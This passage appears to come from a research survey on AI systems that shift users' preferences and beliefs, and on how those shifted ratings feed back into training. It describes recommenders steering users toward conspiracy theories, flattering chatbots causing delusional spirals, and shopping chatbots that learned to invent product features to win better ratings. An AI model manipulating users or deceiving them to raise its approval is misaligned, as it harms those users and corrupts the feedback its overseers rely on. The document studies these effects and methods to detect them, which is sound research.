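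Using only Bob's first judgement would avoid both problems. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, a system following this rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories and steer him back if he lost interest by chance. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because if he still believed the theories, he would ask for more of them.

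### Shortening the horizon

A system with an optimisation horizon of one or two steps, meaning that it adds up scores over only that many steps, would not influence the sceptical Bob. Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out, and removes the reward for influence that raises scores only later.

A short horizon also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the feed less afterwards, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn that encouraging compulsive use increases its reward.

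Erring toward either a shorter or a longer horizon may be unsafe. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing him loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influencing him scores higher overall only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who checked horizons of 3 and 20 would miss the problem.

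It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank the candidates by how long it expects the whole session to last. Each time the developer retrains it, the new predictions reflect what it tends to recommend later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining of this kind leads to the same behaviour as explicit long-term planning if the predictions are accurate and users' responses follow stable patterns. Real platforms meet those conditions only roughly, but a short horizon in each training step still does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, just as selection between versions can reward effects that each learner ignores.

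### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores a system should maximise. A second example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show how the rules differ. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition, which he isn't doing now, but he would hate living as a poet.

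| Notion | Judgement it uses | Sceptical Bob | Ambitious Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Steered | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if he changes only as he would have without the system | Left alone | Left alone |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
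| Final reward | The person's at the end | Steered | Pushed into poetry until the last step |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each moment without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to hold | Left alone | Left alone |

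Three of the rules rely on the person's current judgement. Real-time reward gives the system a reason to make Bob easier to please later. Myopic reward removes that reason, but it pushes Derek into a life he will hate, because he approves of the next step. It would also keep feeding Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them. The constrained version prevents both outcomes by forbidding the system to alter how anyone's judgement develops, but a tutor or therapist under that rule could do little good.

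Relying on a single judgement from another time is no safer. Initial reward can lock in a bad starting point or, as in Derek's case, push people away from it. In another example from the paper, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. To satisfy his original wish, the assistant has to make him anxious enough to aim for three. He then drinks two, which scores −5 by his new judgement.

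Final reward counts only the person's judgement at the end, so earlier objections carry no weight and the system has the most freedom to influence people. Even with a horizon of one step, this rule favours steering Bob, because only the changed Bob's score counts. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, because an annotator rates a response after reading all of it, when its flattery or air of authority may already have influenced her. The comparison is loose, because in practice a reward model combines ratings from many people at many times. That combination amounts to a privileged judgement that nobody deliberately chose.

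A privileged judgement works if the designer picks a good one, but the rule doesn't include a way to pick it. The natural shifts reward looks less arbitrary and allows for people growing up or changing their minds. However, it gives no credit for helping people improve more than they would have alone, and it preserves any ambition, however harmful, that would have lasted without the AI.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious approach. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every judgement the person could reach, and if no other policy that meets this condition is better by one judgement and at least as good by the rest. This can still permit influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant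 may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the two judgements conflict and only inaction passes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule is so conservative that it becomes trivial, because it always permits inaction. This goes slightly too far, since inaction fails the second test in Taylor's case. But their practical worry is reasonable. The more ways a person could change, the more likely it is that any given useful action would be objectionable to at least one of their possible selves.

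All eight rules share a deeper problem because they use only the scores and how they change. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged, but once she has energy she wants more nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule of this kind can do both. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the change is or how it came about.

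### Changed desires and sour grapes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether people have reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. If desires count equally whenever a person has them, he still has a strong reason to write poems, a conclusion he thinks most people would find hard to believe. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, questions Parfit's case for giving such desires no weight.

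Losing a desire because one's values have changed raises a different problem. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man cannot rationally give equal weight to values he now considers worthless, so he should act on the values he now accepts. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because if he can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he expects his ideals to become corrupted, he should trust his earlier ones.

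This advice works for someone deciding at a single moment, but an assistant that serves Bob for ten years has no single moment to refer to. At any point in those years, Bob can say he is acting on the values he accepts then. Similarly, a rater's confidence that her new standard is better doesn't show that it is, because people generally believe their current views are right. A more informative question would be whether she now thinks her old standard was mistaken or has just stopped caring about it. If she has just stopped caring, her two judgements may not conflict.

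One response is to give every version of a person some say. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* treats someone's past, present and future selves as a collective, in which the present self decides but has obligations to the others. This suits a choice such as whether to become a parent, but works less well when an AI system influences which future selves will exist, because the system could then create the selves who vote for what it did. Adjusting the votes doesn't solve this. If the sceptical Bob raised his penalty to outweigh all the later approval, the believing Bob could raise his scores in reply, and they could continue indefinitely.

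Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) raises a similar problem for utilitarianism, the view that society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, so going without them doesn't frustrate his preferences, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster sees the adjustment as unconscious. In his account, it relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

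Two of Elster's objections apply to ratings. First, satisfying an adapted want isn't good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Second, if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. The retraining model described earlier has outcomes like this, where users give the dominant output top marks, but those marks cannot show whether a different output would have been better.

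Adaptation isn't always a mistake, though. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love singing has adjusted her wants to her options, and few people would say she should keep longing for the piano. Unlike the fox, she doesn't need to believe anything false about what she has lost.

### Teaching and manipulation

A good teacher changes what students value, and students often thank her for it. Someone may also thank the system that made him a conspiracy theorist, so gratitude alone does not distinguish education from manipulation. Franklin and colleagues collect several criteria based on how the change happened. One is whether the person could understand why she has the new preference. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character meet this criterion, but subliminal influence does not, because the person is unaware of the process. Another is whether the influence engaged her capacity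 for reflective choice.

Neither criterion requires anyone to intend manipulation, so both can apply to a feedback loop that changes judgments as a by-product. The slanted writing assistants described earlier would do badly on the first, because few users noticed the slant. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar answer and the evidence for it would do well on both. Open flattery is harder to classify, because a user may see exactly what the chatbot is doing and enjoy it.

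Judging the process also has limits. Kanwal and Tran point to Aristotle's view that moral education shapes desire through habit. Children acquire many good habits before they can reflect on them, so strictly requiring reflective choice would mean rejecting much ordinary upbringing. A person can also reason carefully from a biased selection of true facts, and reflection will not show her what was left out.

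### Preferences about one's own preferences

One proposed answer is to ask people how they want to change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, about how they form. Someone who wants to be rid of their prejudiced instincts has a meta-preference, while someone who would welcome a change brought about by argument but not by addiction has a preference-change preference. Alice's request that her assistant refuse any later order for unhealthy food is close to a meta-preference, because she is telling it which of her desires to follow.

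People's preferences about who they become contain information that ordinary ratings leave out. Diana's wish to become someone who exercises and Bob's wish never to become a conspiracy theorist distinguish two cases that would otherwise look alike. Carroll and colleagues' model does not directly let people score the change from one state to another, but they accept that allowing such scores might help capture whether an influence is legitimate.

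But meta-preferences can change too. Once Bob believes the theories, he may be glad that he was converted and want protection from anyone who would change him back. His meta-preferences from before and after the change then conflict, just as his ordinary preferences do. Appealing to what he would want with full information and calm reflection doesn't fully avoid this conflict, because Franklin and colleagues argue that this ideal is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in their more emotional moments. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so someone still has to weigh the two.

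### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose restricting how far a system may move people, whichever preferences are better. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences with the system to her expected preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. At each time t, let

Δ(t) = the distance between her average θ_t with the system and her average θ_t under the baseline.

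The rule then sets two limits:

the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

The main advantage is that a system cannot earn approval by transforming the person who gives it. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the outcome when they look back. That requirement alone would have the same weakness as final reward, but a limit on influence makes the endorsement more meaningful because the person giving it cannot have moved far from the baseline.

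Under this formula, any lasting change, even a small and welcome one, will eventually exceed a fixed budget. Suppose a chatbot shifts someone's taste by 2 points in the first week, and the shift lasts. After 50 weeks it has used 100 points of the budget B, as much as a 10-point shift that lasted ten weeks. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so it allows a sudden shift that is small enough and rules out a gradual one that goes too far.

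Comparing averages creates a larger problem. In the simulation of delusional spirals, an always-flattering chatbot that could invent evidence left about half of its naive users convinced of a falsehood and half of the truth. Their average belief was 50%, the same as if they had never used it. Applying the rule to beliefs would therefore show no influence, even though nearly every user had become almost certain. A developer could avoid this by comparing the full range of outcomes.

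Choosing the baseline again raises the question of whose judgement counts. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. An AI that left those preferences undisturbed would stay within the limit but might fail the person. If most people already use AI every day, it is also hard to know what their preferences would have been without it.

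### Which gaps remain

Factual accuracy is the clearest standard that doesn't change with the rater. If a chatbot gives a wrong date, the date is still wrong even if users have grown fond of the chatbot and approve of the answer. Kanwal and Tran use this kind of standard in another of their constraints, which requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. The constraint does not cover moral disagreement.

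This constraint detects the spiral that the averages missed. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between a person's stated probability and the truth, counted as 0 or 1. A user who gives the falsehood a 50% chance has an error of 0.25. If half of the users move from 50% to 99% and half to 1%, the average error nearly doubles, to about 0.49, although the average belief is still 50%. Calculating the score requires someone who knows the answer, and experts who rely on the same AI may share its mistakes.

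Rater drift can also still be measured, because measuring it requires no fixed standard. For matters of taste, however, a developer can report a gap only by stating which judgement it is measured against. In the earlier example with two outputs, approval calculated with users' current weights rose far above approval calculated with their original weights, but calling the lower figure the true quality would assume that the original weights were right.

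Sometimes the available judgements agree. The person who always preferred to be left alone gave the influencing system 185 points over ten steps, against 50 for inaction. His first scoring rule alone gives influence 5 points and inaction 50, and his second alone gives influence 205 and inaction 250. Both rules favour inaction, so the influencing system's higher measured approval is misleading whichever rule is treated as his real judgement.

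Many preferences also depend partly on factual beliefs. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed the students' educational preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could score outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct. If Alice's assistant soothed her with false claims about her diet, her later approval depends on an error, and it makes sense to ask what she would say without it. If she understands the risks and has come to care more about fast food than about her health, the difference between her old and new judgements is not a factual one.

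## Detecting and weakening the loop

A developer can find out whether raters have changed without deciding whose judgement should count. When ratings rise after an update, the outputs may be better, or the raters may have become easier to please. To tell which, the developer needs ratings of both old and new outputs from people who have used the system and from people who haven't.

### Two sets of answers and two groups of raters

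Suppose a chatbot's average rating was 7.0 out of 10 before an update and is 8.0 a year later. The developer has saved some of the old answers and recruits two groups of raters: people who have used the chatbot and people who never have. Both groups rate old and new answers to the same questions, in random order, without knowing which version wrote them.

| Raters | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
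| Unexposed | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Exposed | 7.4 | 8.0 |

By the unexposed raters' standard, the new answers are no better than the old ones. The exposed raters give the old answers 0.4 points more than the unexposed raters do, which is general leniency. They also prefer the new answers to the old by 0.6 points, a preference that the unexposed raters don't share, so it reflects a taste for the new version's style. Together these account for the whole rise:

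8.0 − 7.0 = 0 (improvement) + 0.4 (leniency) + 0.6 (taste)

Simpler tests would miss part of this. If only current users compared the versions, the new one would lead by 0.6 points and look like an improvement. If they also rated the old answers a second time, the developer would find the 0.4-point change in their ratings but still credit the new model with the 0.6-point lead. The correction in the Duke University study of research ideas has the same limit, because it relied on the same researchers' ratings of one unchanged idea.

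Leniency does little harm when people choose between two answers, because it raises both scores equally. But a preference for the new style favors answers written in that style, so it would push the next reward model further towards it.

### What happened to ratings of unchanged models

The largest study of drifting standards found that raters became harsher. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. When the same voters were compared over time, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so a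 change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. In terms of the invented example, voters became less lenient while their taste apparently stayed the same, although opposite shifts in different pairs could cancel out in the average.

This drift can hide a real improvement. Based on head-to-head results, a typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

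Chen and colleagues think better AI raised people's expectations, which would be rater drift. But they did not know which other systems the voters had used, and anything else that grew steadily over those months could have contributed. Their data also did not include the text of the questions, and the questions may have become harder in ways that the site's difficulty labels did not reflect. The trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English.

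### Who counts as unexposed

People who have never used a chatbot are becoming rare, and they probably differ from users in age, interests and attitudes to technology. Newcomers to a particular service are a poor substitute. On Chatbot Arena, people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined, presumably because they had already used better AI elsewhere.

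A developer could define exposure more narrowly by withholding an update from a random group of users for a few months. Random assignment makes the groups alike, but both have already used AI for years, so comparing them measures only the drift that the update caused. Google's experiments with search ads similarly showed the same page to people with different histories.

If random assignment isn't possible, the developer can compare the groups' ratings before the launch. If the future users already rated the old answers 0.3 points higher than the other group did, only 0.1 of the later 0.4-point difference is drift.

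The exposed raters may also have learned something, which is harder to rule out. Perhaps the new version states its doubts openly, and users have found that this saves them from mistakes. The unexposed raters would then be wrong to see no improvement. Planting known errors in some answers would help settle this. If the exposed raters catch more of the errors, they have probably learned to judge better. If they catch fewer and still give higher ratings, they have probably become less careful. This test can't be used for questions of taste, which have no known errors to plant. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar test to find out whether harsher voters have a higher standard or read more closely.

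### Why users' choices don't reveal their biases

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can be impossible to detect biased users from the choices they already make, a method that would save the time needed to recruit raters. The paper's simulated user repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice succeeds and learns which option to prefer. A biased user misperceives some of the results.

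Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. She will think it succeeds 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, and will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if that were the real rate. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, classifiers given only the choices identified the biased users with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. An observer who also saw the real results could tell the users apart. So a user's steady preference for a chatbot's flattering answers can't show whether those answers help her or only seem to.

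The proof covers a bias of fixed strength, whereas someone with confirmation bias discounts more of an option's failures the surer she is that it works. Biechy and colleagues could detect this bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly, because only an unbiased user gives up on it. The test took 16 rounds when the observer controlled the user's choices and 27 when the user chose freely.

A company running this test on real customers would have to deliberately make its product fail them. Biechy and colleagues, who have not tried the test on people, consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive and say that fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test also cannot detect a fixed bias in a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes.

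A model that retrains on people it has already influenced can look more accurate on its training sample than it is in the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on this gap, which rises as more of the sample reacts to the model. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite.

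The paper illustrates this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). If all of these changes were reactions to a model's predictions, the model's error could be up to 0.30 larger in the population, on a scale where always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.69. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of that limit. This is a worst-case figure, so the real difference could be much smaller.

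The first model in such a series has the strongest guarantee, because it learned from people who had not yet reacted. But later samples help estimate how many people react, which tightens the guarantee. A chatbot developer could apply the same idea by treating early ratings as the main standard and using later ones to measure drift.

### Ratings given after the consequences

Detecting a change in raters does not by itself stop their ratings from shaping the next model. Context swapping changes which users get which version, reference data and judge filters change what goes into training, and limits on influence restrict how much a system may change people. A developer can also change how it collects ratings, starting with when people give them.

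People who rate shopping advice immediately are partly rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and a chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate by revealing the outcome before the rating. They trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see the products' features. Another language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the advice. In the hindsight version, this model learned whether the product met its needs before rating the advice. When a customer needed 8K resolution and no product offered it, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

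The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

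This method requires simulating what happens next, which is simple for a product feature and much harder for a career move or a quarrel. Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations, though their theory allows for some simulation errors. As long as the simulator isn't shown what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't get a better outcome by exaggerating. In the notation used earlier, hindsight corrects a rater's false picture of x but does not restore an earlier θ. Alice, whose assistant made her content to abandon her diet, could see exactly how she had eaten and still approve.

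Waiting for real consequences avoids having to simulate them, but it is slow and intrusive. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asked them again when an email on a similar subject suggested they had acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned it had been repealed.

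Of five qualities, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and the sample was small, so the result could be due to chance. The extension also had to process people's chats and emails, though it kept their browsing history on their own computers unless they agreed to share it. The questions themselves may have changed the raters. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her.

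Larger but less direct evidence comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. According to The Decoder, ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgements or advice, and some users expressed regret. Ratings did not fall below average when users had adopted false beliefs. People who still believe an error can't use hindsight to correct their rating.

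### Long-term satisfaction and factual checks

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would stop rewarding answers whose appeal fades, as the appeal of warm chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But at the pace of GPT-4o's updates, two or three new versions would arrive during a six-month test, and it would be hard to tell which one had satisfied users. Dissatisfied users may also have left by then, and if the AI had caused a lasting change in what people want, the result would still look like success.

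Checks against facts avoid this because they make part of the score independent of users' judgment. In the shopping study, whether a product had 8K resolution could be checked, and the value of people's decisions differed by 0.59 points between chatbots with nearly equal immediate ratings. But someone has to know the right answers, which takes more work outside fields such as mathematics and programming. The checks also miss answers that mislead through their selection of true facts. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm was concentrated in non-technical subjects such as relationships and lifestyle, where many questions have no agreed answer to check against.

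### Archived ratings

A developer can keep later changes in people's judgement from reaching the next model by training the reward model only on ratings collected before people used the system. Storing these ratings costs little, but they go out of date as models produce new kinds of answers, which may be partly why one of Nie and colleagues' reward models soon agreed less often with annotators. Reusing old ratings also preserves the early raters' mistakes.

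Archived outputs can serve as a reference for detecting changes in raters' judgments. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models, 17 of which had received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on its own pairs. This reduced the average increase from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They suggest that saved pairs of questions and answers would be a stricter reference, because even an unchanged model keeps receiving new questions.

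This method removes only drift that affects all models alike. In the invented example, the developer would subtract 0.4 from the new version's rating but still credit it with the 0.6 points that come from a new taste. Not every change in standards should be corrected, since people's needs can grow. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a fixed-standard measure alongside a current one.

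### Discounting opinions that came from the AI

If a user repeats a chatbot's opinion and the chatbot treats it as independent support, the chatbot counts the same evidence twice, as in the lock-in model. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to avoid this double counting, using reports labelled with the earlier reports they came from.

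In one example, a valve has a 65% chance of being open. Ava, who was right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements, checks it and finds it open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it. Ava's check raises the probability to 85%, and Cleo's report should leave it there. A model that counted Cleo's report as a second, equally reliable check would raise it to 94%.

The training rewarded models for keeping their answer the same when a report only repeated old evidence, and for giving new evidence the same weight however many repetitions came before it. The researchers tested two small models, each with about 4 billion parameters, against copies trained without these rewards. After eight repetitions, the ordinary copy of one model had shifted by about 1.01 in log-odds, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. With the extra training, the shift was 0.09, enough to move 50% to 52%. Overall, the training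 cut the shift from repeated evidence by 89 to 91% and errors in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44%.

They also simulated a feedback loop in which the more confident a model was, the more people repeated its opinion back to it. After three rounds, the specially trained models had drifted less, responded more accurately to new evidence and ended closer to the correct probability. On average, errors on these three measures were 65 to 77% smaller for one model and 79 to 91% smaller for the other.

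The people in the simulation followed a fixed rule, and every label was correct. In practice, someone would have to record where each opinion came from. Labelling a repetition as new evidence would count it twice, while the opposite mistake would leave new evidence with no effect. The extra training also helped the models less with unfamiliar starting probabilities and track records, where it reduced errors in responding to new evidence by only 11 to 14%.

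Labels would be hardest to supply for opinions that people have absorbed from an AI without noticing, as many users of Jakesch and colleagues' slanted writing assistants apparently did. If such a user later tells a chatbot her opinion, neither she nor the chatbot can determine how much of it came from an AI. Labeling therefore suits documents and quotations with a traceable history better than it suits ratings.

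### AI judges

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not break the loop. A judge with fixed weights and no memory of earlier sessions does not develop new preferences through use, but its existing preferences usually come from human ratings or from text that reflects human tastes. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (which scores answers much as a reward model does) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

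The shopping chatbots provide further evidence, because the immediate ratings used to train them came from a language model. It rated exaggeration highly, as a hopeful customer might, and the chatbots learned to deceive. Training on ratings from the same kind of judge after it had seen the outcome produced more honest chatbots, so the improvement came from showing the judge the outcome.

A fixed AI judge, like an archived rater, applies a stable standard that may be wrong or out of date. It could still be useful in the four-way comparison as an extra rater that scores the old and new answers under identical conditions. Retraining the judge on users' latest ratings keeps it current, but also brings any drift in their judgement back into the evaluation.
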